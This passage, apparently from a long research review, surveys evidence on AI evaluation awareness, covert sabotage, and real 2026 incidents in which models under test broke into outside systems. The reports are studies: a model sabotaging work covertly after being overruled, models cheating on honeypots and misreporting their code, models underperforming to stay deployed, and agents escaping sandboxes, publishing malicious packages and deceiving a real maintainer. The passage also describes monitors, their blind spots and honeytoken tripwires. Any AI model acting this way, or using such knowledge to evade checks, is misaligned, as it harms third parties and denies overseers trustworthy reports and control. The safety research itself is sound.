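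There is disagreement about whether behaviour like this counts as misalignment. Lindner and colleagues separate genuine misalignment from misbehaviour that a prompt induces, and see the investigator's results as a way to tell them apart. On this view, a model that sabotages after reading one dramatic sentence, but almost never otherwise, has no lasting aim. It couldn't carry out a plan spanning several tasks, because it would stop pursuing it once the sentence was gone. Counting such cases as scheming would exaggerate the danger and send developers looking for a hidden goal that doesn't exist.

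The opposing view is that a model so sensitive to a phrase is misaligned for practical purposes. Developers don't know most of these phrases and can't keep them all out of the emails, tickets and documents that agents read. Damage to a company's systems is the same whether the model was pursuing a goal or playing a villain. It is also unclear how much a model that readily acts out misalignment differs from one that could easily become misaligned.

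Sabotage that depends on one sentence is weak evidence that a model has a secret goal, but it still affects how risky the model is to use, by an amount that depends on how common the trigger is. With the rates from the budget scenario, if one task in ten contained such a threat, the overall rate would be 0.8%, four times the rate without it. If one task in 1,000 did, the overall rate would stay at about 0.2%. A real workplace is probably closer to the second case, although someone who wanted an agent to misbehave could add the sentence on purpose.

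### A staged laboratory with the same model

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, got a very different result with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made it the main research agent on a fictional alignment project at Google DeepMind. The project messages it read showed that it had already objected on ethical grounds to an experiment due to start that night, and that the project lead had overruled it and restricted where it could post.

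The model interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs. It told the team in 8 of those runs, and in the other 11 it interfered covertly and presented the work as normal. Eleven other models were run 20 times each, and there was one case of covert interference across all of their runs.

These figures are consistent with the zero from the honeypot tasks. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so 11 out of 20 doesn't estimate how often the model would commit sabotage in other scenarios. Even for this scenario, a 95% confidence interval is about 34% to 74%.

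In the staged laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged work covertly even though nobody told it to and no prompt gave it an explicit goal to scheme for. The researchers had written objections into the project's history and attributed them to the model, and it acted on them. The absence of sabotage in the honeypot tasks therefore doesn't mean that the model sabotages covertly only when given such a goal. Upgrading a monitor or adding a feature gives a model much less to object to, so the honeypot tasks are mainly evidence about routine work and don't show what the model would do in a serious disagreement with the people it works for.

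Role-play might explain the difference, since Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility of a test in 12 of the 20 runs, more than any other model. It sabotaged covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. If it had only been acting out a story, we might expect a wider gap. But with so few runs, a real difference could easily go unnoticed, and the model may also have suspected a test without mentioning it.

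## Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test

In the staged laboratory, Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged work covertly even after mentioning that it might be in a test. So to judge how far to distrust a model's test results, developers need to know both how often it recognises tests and whether recognising them changes its behaviour. The most direct way to check for a change in behaviour is to run the same test twice, changing only what the model believes about its situation.

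### One line added to a honeypot

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reported an experiment of this kind two days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. peralice, a pseudonymous researcher, was already testing models on a benchmark of honeypots in which they can cheat. The bait is a shortcut to a good result on the assigned task, not an escape route, so the experiment tests honesty about work and does not directly show whether a model would leave its sandbox.

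peralice ran Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on one honeypot with the usual prompt. In other runs the prompt began with an extra line: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 seemed to peralice like the first model whose cheating depends on whether someone tells it that it is being tested. Days earlier, peralice had written about how often models keep cheating when the test is obvious.

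The post plots 95% confidence intervals around the four rates and calls the exercise "very tentative". Fable 5.2's drop of 27 points is too large to be chance unless there were very few runs. With 50 runs in each condition, the interval for that drop would be about 12 to 42 points. Showing that the two models differ takes more data, because the change in each model's rate is uncertain. Fable 5.2's drop exceeds Fable 5.1's by 23 points, but with 50 runs in each condition the margin of error on that gap would be about 25 points, so the models might not differ at all. With 100 runs, the margin would be about 17 points, too small to account for the gap.

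It is also unclear what the added line did. A model told that a benchmark "measures agent behaviour" may take this as a hint to behave well, and plain instructions can have an effect of about this size. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises with three different prompts. Warnings against cheating, the sternest of which threatened automatic failure, cut it from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more when warned. The tasks were presumably recognisable as exercises with or without the warning, so the drop can't have come from the models realising they were being tested. If Fable 5.2 treated the added line as an instruction, it is simply better than Fable 5.1 at following hints, which is much less worrying than behaving well only when watched.

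If the line reduced cheating by informing the model that it was in a test, the 27 points may understate the effect of recognition, because Fable 5.2 could have recognised the test in some of the ordinary runs too. If it cheats in 7% of runs when it knows it is in a test, and it recognised 40% of the ordinary runs, then by the formula used for Siren it would have cheated in 52% of the runs it took to be real (60% of 52% plus 40% of 7% is 34%). That is close to Fable 5.1's 57%. On these assumptions, most of the apparent improvement between the two versions would come from recognising the test. None of it would if Fable 5.2 never recognised the test without being told.

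### The task with real flaws

Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time across the benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Its rate was close to zero in nearly every honeypot. peralice wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, and at first thought the graders had wrongly flagged even the remaining cases, because Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. Closer inspection showed that the model was lying about the numbers in its code. It claimed to have used slightly different ones, and the difference mattered to what the code did.

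This also casts some doubt on the low rates. A model that misreports its work well enough to mislead a person skimming the transcript might also mislead an automatic grader. If so, part of the improvement would come from better concealment.

For comparison, peralice gave Fable 5.2 a task with exploitable flaws from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark. The task was not a honeypot, and its target score was raised so that the model couldn't easily reach it. Fable 5.2 cheated, partly by tailoring its solution to the cases used for scoring.

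One task is very little evidence, and the source of its flaws isn't the only way it differs from the honeypots. Terminal-Bench is also a test, so the result doesn't show a model misbehaving in what it believed was real work. But it counts against the idea that Fable 5.2 has stopped taking shortcuts in general. peralice judged that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5, which makes the step change narrower than the benchmark suggested.

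The post was originally called "Fable 5.2 is Very, Very Paranoid". peralice changed the title after a comment by a reader, Tim Hua, and is "no longer quite so sure" that the description was true. The new title still describes the model as understanding its situation much better, but no longer suggests that it is on guard everywhere.

### Three ways to measure awareness

peralice told the model that it was in a test. Most research measures how often models work this out for themselves, and the rates depend heavily on the method.

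The easiest method is to search what the model writes, including its reasoning, for remarks about being tested. This misses any awareness the model doesn't write down, and the count can change for reasons unrelated to awareness. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, such remarks were about 30% more common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mostly to more frequent and differently worded refusals, and less to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

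If a model's reasoning doesn't mention being tested, that is also becoming weaker evidence that the model hasn't recognised the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. A model with that ability could leave out a suspicion that it is being tested, although the ability doesn't show that it has ever done so.

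Researchers can instead use interpretability tools, which turn some of a network's internal activity into something a person or another model can read. These tools can detect a suspicion of being tested that the model never states. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, reports that such tools detected Mythos recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning. But the output needs interpretation, and activity that looks like "this is a test" may partly reflect a more general sense that something about the request is odd.

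The third method is to show a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from comparable real use, and ask which is the test. Souly and colleagues at AISI used this method and found much more awareness than Krakovna and colleagues reported for Gemini. The Google DeepMind team hasn't tried it but expects it would raise the team's own numbers. The team would treat the higher numbers as an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because it is much easier for a model to identify a test when it knows that one of two transcripts is a test than when it sees a single transcript alone.

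How often a model mentions that it is being tested seems to be a lower bound on how well it can recognise tests, and the bound can be loose. Suppose a model's suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 in real work and 1 in tests. If the model mentions a test only when its suspicion passes 2, it will do so in 16% of tests and about 2% of real jobs. Given one transcript of each kind, the same model would pick out the test 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The 76% measures the model's capability to recognise tests, while the 16% is closer to a measure of propensity.

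The DeepMind team gives two further reasons for the gap with AISI. AISI had to adapt outside code to resemble Anthropic's, while DeepMind used its own internal code directly, and Claude models seem more aware of tests than Gemini models. Comparing the two teams' rates therefore can't separate the effects of the method, the realism of the test and the model.

Even with a single method, the rate of suspicion depends on what researchers count. In AISI's tests, one run can contain several branches, which are alternative continuations of the same conversation. If a model voiced suspicion in 10% of branches and each run had five independent branches, 41% of runs would contain suspicion in at least one branch. Souly and colleagues report the average rate over branches, the share of runs with suspicion in any branch, and the rate for the last branch alone.

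### Mythos 5.2 and the 43%

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 uses internal readouts to measure evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's behavioural audit, and a judge model scores it for awareness from 1 to 10. The card reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more.

| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
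| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 requires the readouts to connect the model's awareness with a concrete choice or action. Scores from 2 to 5 cover weak evidence of awareness, and awareness with no effect on what the model does. The 43% therefore excludes transcripts in which Mythos 5.2 recognised the test but carried on regardless, so the share with any awareness is probably higher.

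The 43% is based on a judge's inference, from one run at a time, that awareness shaped a choice. That choice might have been to refuse, to misbehave or to word an answer differently, and the judge doesn't compare the run with another in which Mythos 5.2 had no suspicion. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the model behaved better than it otherwise would have.

cheema's main complaint is that the system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect that recognising a test has on behaviour. cheema also finds the card's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete, so that even how often models recognise a test is unclear. Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied.

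The complaint is fair, because the missing numbers could change the conclusion. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audit transcripts (an invented figure) and awareness of being tested shapes a choice in 43%. If awareness prevented misbehaviour in a tenth of that 43%, the rate without it would be 6.3%. If awareness instead caused half of the observed misbehaviour, the rate without it would be 1%.

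A high rate of test recognition is also not a failure by Anthropic's standard. Its document on how Claude should behave allows the model to point out that it may be in a test, as long as it behaves consistently whether or not it is. A model could recognise every test and still have this consistency, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, and its test results would then be trustworthy.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, so peralice's experiment supplies one estimate of the kind that cheema asks for. The model cheated less on that honeypot when it was given the line, so its behaviour depended on whether it recognised a test, unless it took the line as an instruction. But peralice picked that honeypot because Fable 5.2 cheats on it. In most of the others there was almost no cheating for the line to reduce.

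### Turning awareness down

Telling a model that it is being tested can only raise its awareness of the test. To see how it behaves with less awareness, researchers find a pattern of internal activity that accompanies thoughts of being tested and weaken it while the model works. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and reported "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", in a passage quoted by *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card. The model became more willing to go along with harmful system prompts and misuse, but most other measures changed little.

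Anthropic offers two interpretations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than the tests suggest. Alternatively, assessing whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also help guard against misuse in real deployment. The second interpretation is plausible because a contrived story should make a model more cautious whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. According to the commentary, the hypothesis shouldn't be so difficult to test.

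The modest effect isn't very reassuring, though. According to the same commentary, the intervention made Opus 4.6 mention being tested less often but reduced its unstated awareness much less. If much of that awareness remained, the experiment would underestimate how much awareness affects behaviour.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, an earlier paper from 2025, raised and lowered test awareness in several openly available models. This changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests and went along with stereotypes. The size and direction of the change differed from model to model, so a correction worked out for one can't simply be applied to another.

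*eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* describes a related study of six models over 32,000 runs. Prompt framing predicted changes in the models' refusal rates better than their statements about being tested did. This is a correlation, and the study concerns refusals, not cheating. But a developer who looked only for stated awareness would have missed much of the change in behaviour. No single added clause had a statistically reliable effect in that study, which makes the large effect of peralice's one line more surprising.

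### When recognition makes conduct worse

So far, models have mostly behaved better when they recognised a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which a model behaved worse. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and then decrypted its answers instead of doing the research.

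Meta's Muse Spark model also behaved badly in tests it had recognised. Apollo Research, which ran the tests, had never seen a model say so often that it was being tested, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and called scenarios "classic alignment honeypots". It still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed to stay deployed.

Gemini has done something similar in Gram's simulated workplaces. It typically acts more safely when it recognises a test, but sometimes it concludes that the test measures its ability to deceive and that it should pass. When a reader asked which response was more common, one of the DeepMind researchers answered that any average would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

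These cases suggest that a model's behaviour depends on what kind of test it thinks it is in. A model has a reason to get hold of the answers if it believes someone is scoring its answers, and a reason to behave if it believes someone is scoring its conduct. Fable 5.2 cheated much less with peralice's line, which specified conduct, but it cheated on Terminal-Bench, which scores results. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it would explain why the direction varies so much. It would also mean that we can't predict what a model will do just from knowing that it recognised a test.

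### How awareness has grown

In March 2025, Apollo Research (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always correctly identified one of its scenarios as a test of alignment. At the time, Apollo had noticed such awareness in only some leading models, especially versions of Claude. In June 2026, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone within months from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones. In December, OpenAI said that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

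Developers don't seem to be teaching models to recognise tests deliberately. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by a researcher who worked on training models not to scheme, describes one attempt to avoid it. The team removed every example that showed evaluation awareness from the data used early in training, but awareness still rose over the rest of a short training run. The researcher expects the same at any company that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. If so, later models will recognise more tests even if developers don't intend it.

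METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When asked whether it agreed that the model couldn't be hiding misaligned goals, METR answered "Uncertain", partly because artificial honeypots are less informative when models can recognise them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

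### How far the comparison with fingerprinting goes

Some intruders can identify an internet honeypot and avoid it, so the most skilled visitors to a honeypot are the most likely to be missing from its records. Models that recognise tests bias results in a similar way, but every copy of a model has the same skill, so the bias mainly affects comparisons between models. If a newer model takes planted escape routes less often than an older one, it may only be better at recognising the test.

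In other ways the tester is much better off. Unlike the teams that scanned the internet for honeypots, a tester knows which transcripts are tests and can work out exactly how often a model identifies them. A model can't leave the test the way an intruder can leave a honeypot, and the tester records everything the model does. The tester can also rerun the same situation with one line changed, or with part of the model's internal activity weakened, which a honeypot's owner can't do with an intruder.

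Models differ most from intruders in what they do after recognising a trap. Intruders who spot a decoy nearly always have the same reason to avoid it, so they usually leave it alone. Fable 5.1 cheated almost as much after being told about the test as it had before, and Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp and took the answers. The earlier formula, that recognised bait is never taken, therefore fits intruders reasonably well but models only some of the time.

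Mistaking a real system for a fake one also has different consequences for intruders and AI models. An intruder who takes a real server for a decoy leaves it alone, which benefits the owner. The hypothetical model that suspects a test in about 2% of real jobs would do so about 23,000 times in a million. Users would benefit slightly if suspicion made the model more careful, but if it has learned that nothing in a test is real, it may do things to their systems that it would never do if it believed the systems were real.

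## Real ways out left open by mistake in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each found that models they were testing had attacked real computer systems or real people. Nobody had planted the openings as bait, so the incidents are a check on planted tests such as Siren. The check is imperfect because the testers had told several of the models that they were in a simulation.

All of the incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Most were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data, the flag. Unlike Siren's agents, which have ordinary engineering work to do, models in these exercises are supposed to attack something. The testers had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. We can therefore infer little from the incidents about how often the same models would attack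 anyone in ordinary use.

### Anthropic's searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents involving six runs.

In four of those runs, Opus 4.7 got into the systems of a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour before PyPI removed it, and the model then reached a real security company's database. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems, then identified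 the company as real and stopped. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while gathering material for METR. In one of them, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

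Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

The new search found all four incidents, which is encouraging, but its designers already knew about them. Even if the four had been a random sample, finding them all would be compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%.

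Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Most of the runs probably had no open connection, so this is not the rate at which Claude uses a real opening. Calculating a figure comparable with Siren's would require the number of runs in which Claude had both a way out and a reason to take it.

Irregular, an outside company, built all the exercises involved, and a misunderstanding with Anthropic left the connection open. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular also found that OpenAI's models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional company. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic incidents as a supply problem rather than four independent model failures. The shared supplier explains why the openings existed, but not why the models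 behaved so differently after getting through them.

### AISI's unenforced limits

AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. No agent escaped, and AISI found none that tried to break out of its sandbox. The agents did go beyond the test's intended scope, which nothing enforced.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Nine of those 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the other was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

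In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs might have gone differently without them.

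AISI's own mistakes contributed too. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no permitted solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

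OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model, whose agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They reached dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and obtained limited private data and credentials. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data or its products.

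The agents were mainly trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a difficult hacking evaluation. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the right answer but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader required more.

These agents' intentions are easier to read than those of the models at Anthropic. Some wrote that they were attacking a third party and that this was arguably unauthorised. One hesitated over this, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.

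### What Mythos 5 appeared to believe

In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not specify which systems were in scope. A model that believed this and attacked a real server would have been doing what the testers asked. In July, Anthropic roughly agreed, describing the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and the models' false belief as arguably reasonable.

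By September Anthropic had changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the output from the PyPI run, one piece at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real. During the run itself, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet in only 1% of its steps.

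Part of that gap is reasonable, because the copies hadn't been told at the start of an exercise that nothing was real. If a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation and sees something four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it should still be 96% sure. After five independent signs of that strength, it should be only 9% sure. Mythos 5 saw hundreds of outputs, and its confidence hardly changed. The best defence of the model is that the signs weren't independent, since a very good simulation would reproduce them all.

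Anthropic's researchers therefore tested whether the belief affected what the model did. They replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays with or without them.

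If Mythos 5 went ahead only because it thought nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it act less often, but "might be real" still leaves room for doubt. When the researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package there, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it. It seems to have held back only when it was nearly certain that the harm would be real, rather than being indifferent to real harm.

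*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more worrying result from AISI's incident. A long-running agent periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary, and Mythos 5's summary had misleadingly used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation.

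With about four facts added to the summary, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 added, it continued the attack in every run. When the summary also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Where the information appeared may partly explain the difference between the two experiments. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. At AISI, the facts were in a summary of work already under way. Siren's large improvement from stated rules may therefore overstate how well such rules would work in long runs like those in Anthropic's incidents, which lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

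### Honest mistake or motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, which was correct. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so the researchers rule out lack of ability and suspect motivated reasoning.

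The errors all favored the same conclusion, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so a model arguing for that had plenty of good reasons available and little need for bad ones. A model that honestly believed the wrong answer would also give bad reasons only for that answer. The difference between what Mythos 5 said when questioned and what it did is better evidence, because an honest mistake about the maintainer should affect both.

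But that gap depends somewhat on what the models were asked. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

Anthropic used interpretability tools to check whether Mythos 5's internal signals matched its words. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment a simulation, the tools found an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

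None of this resembles scheming for a hidden goal. Anthropic found no aim beyond the assigned task in its incidents and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. But at AISI, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after a maintainer publicly challenged its code. That behavior is ambiguous, because an agent that believed the maintainer was a character in the exercise would also try to fool them.

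A model's claim that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for bad behaviour, though, because models sometimes make the same claim during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in the company's internal use. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. Their recommendation applies directly to planted tests, where the model's claim is usually true.

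### How the models responded to signs of reality

| Model in Anthropic's incidents | How it interpreted the signs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Explained nearly all of them away | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Concluded that it was in a replica of the internet, then recognised a real company | Stopped |

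Opus 4.7 correctly identified the attack as real but mistakenly treated it as permitted. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to. But that was lucky. In replays that began when the model recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time, but it might never have stopped if its choices were strongly linked.

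Permission to give up helped far more. When the researchers offered the research model a way to end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay within four steps of losing its original target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, and OpenAI also lists the lack of a safe exit among the causes of its incident. In Siren, agents also reached outside less often when they had a tool for reporting problems.

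### Why newer models did better

Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises, running each one two to five times per model.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
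|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic thinks changes in training explain the improvement in its models, although it couldn't find a single root cause of the original problem. Its best evidence is an experiment in which adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation that the company had kept out of training. But that evaluation did not measure attacks.

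AISI isn't confident that better alignment explains the improvement. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Claude models mentioned this much more often, so they may have held back because they recognised the test.

As with Siren, recognition alone could explain these results only if it were almost complete. If Opus 5 would otherwise have attacked as often as Mythos 5, its recognition rate would have to be 98%. Inability is an unlikely explanation for the newer Claude models, which mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping, but a more likely one for GPT-5.5, which mostly cited practical obstacles. Training therefore probably accounts for much of the improvement here too.

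The size of the improvement is much less certain. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did less than three times better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation and at least 60 times better in AISI's. Anthropic says Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Even the 30% figure is therefore hard to apply to real systems.

Newer models aren't always better behaved. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than OpenAI's two earlier models. Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it received were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real targets.

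### What planned tests had missed

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published the month before these discoveries, rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 frequently ran out of room to continue. Anthropic admits that its audit gave no warning. It had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

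The incidents revealed different things about capability. Anthropic's models used basic techniques but persisted for a surprisingly long time. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but its agents found and combined several previously unknown flaws, and shared their discoveries. A sandbox with deliberate weaknesses could not have revealed this ability. AISI observed sustained deception of real people for the first time.

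The testers noticed most of this late.

| Incident | First known activity | When the tester noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | August |
| Anthropic, the other three | From April | 24 July |
| OpenAI | 12 May | 19 July, though one team saw signs in late May |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July |

Outsiders sometimes responded before the organizations running the agents did. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. AISI detected its case through general security monitoring because it had no monitoring on the evaluation itself. A honeytoken might have raised an alarm earlier in some of these cases.

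OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but hadn't run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is favourable because OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic tested similar monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them, too, to classify the environment as a simulation.

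## Decoy credentials and services for AI agents at work

A honeytoken that guards a company's systems has a more modest purpose than the bait in Siren. It only has to warn its owner that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't, soon enough for the owner to stop it. The owner doesn't need to work out how the agent would behave if nobody were testing it. In December 2026, about four months after discovering that its models had broken into other companies' systems, Anthropic published a test of honeytokens used this way.

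### Anthropic's replay

The software that runs an agent sends the language model a new request at every step, and the request normally includes what the agent has just read. Anthropic's system searches these requests for honeytokens that the owner has left in areas the agent shouldn't enter. If the system finds one, it blocks the request from reaching the model, so the agent can't take its next step.

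A traditional honeytoken raises an alarm when someone tries to use it. This system can raise one earlier, as soon as an agent has read the token, but reading a password is weaker evidence of bad intent than trying to log in with it.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* that the researchers tried the system on 1,753 recorded Siren sessions. They counted a session as an escape if a tripwire outside the inner sandbox had fired, which happened in 1,294 sessions. They then replayed the sessions to see how often a honeytoken appeared in the material the model was reading. The system would have blocked a request in 1,209 of the 1,294 escapes (93%), though in 11 of those the model had already seen the secret.

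The 93% rate may not hold in other sandboxes. Siren has only 26 sandboxes, with about 50 escapes each on average, and the system missed 85 escapes in total. If honeytokens worked perfectly in 24 sandboxes and hardly ever in the other two, the overall rate would be about the same. A company whose sandbox resembled one of those two would get very little protection.

Agents escaped in 74% of these sessions, while the newer Claude models reached outside in at most 32% of Siren's scenarios, so the replayed sessions can't be an ordinary sample of the newer models' behaviour. This matters only if newer models escape in different ways, which they might. The total also leaves out escapes that set off no tripwire, and an agent that avoided the tripwires might well have avoided the honeytokens too.

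A replay also can't show what an agent would have done after the block. Anthropic warns that if subagents fail when they read a honeytoken, the model that delegated work to them may look for a way around the error. By default the block can spread to that model too, but only a live test could show how often this would prevent a workaround.

The blocking also lets anyone who gets hold of one of a company's honeytokens stop the company's agents from working. They can do this by inserting the token into the company's requests, and it works until the company replaces the token. Juels and Rivest worried about similar pranks with honeywords.

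### Honest agents that take the bait

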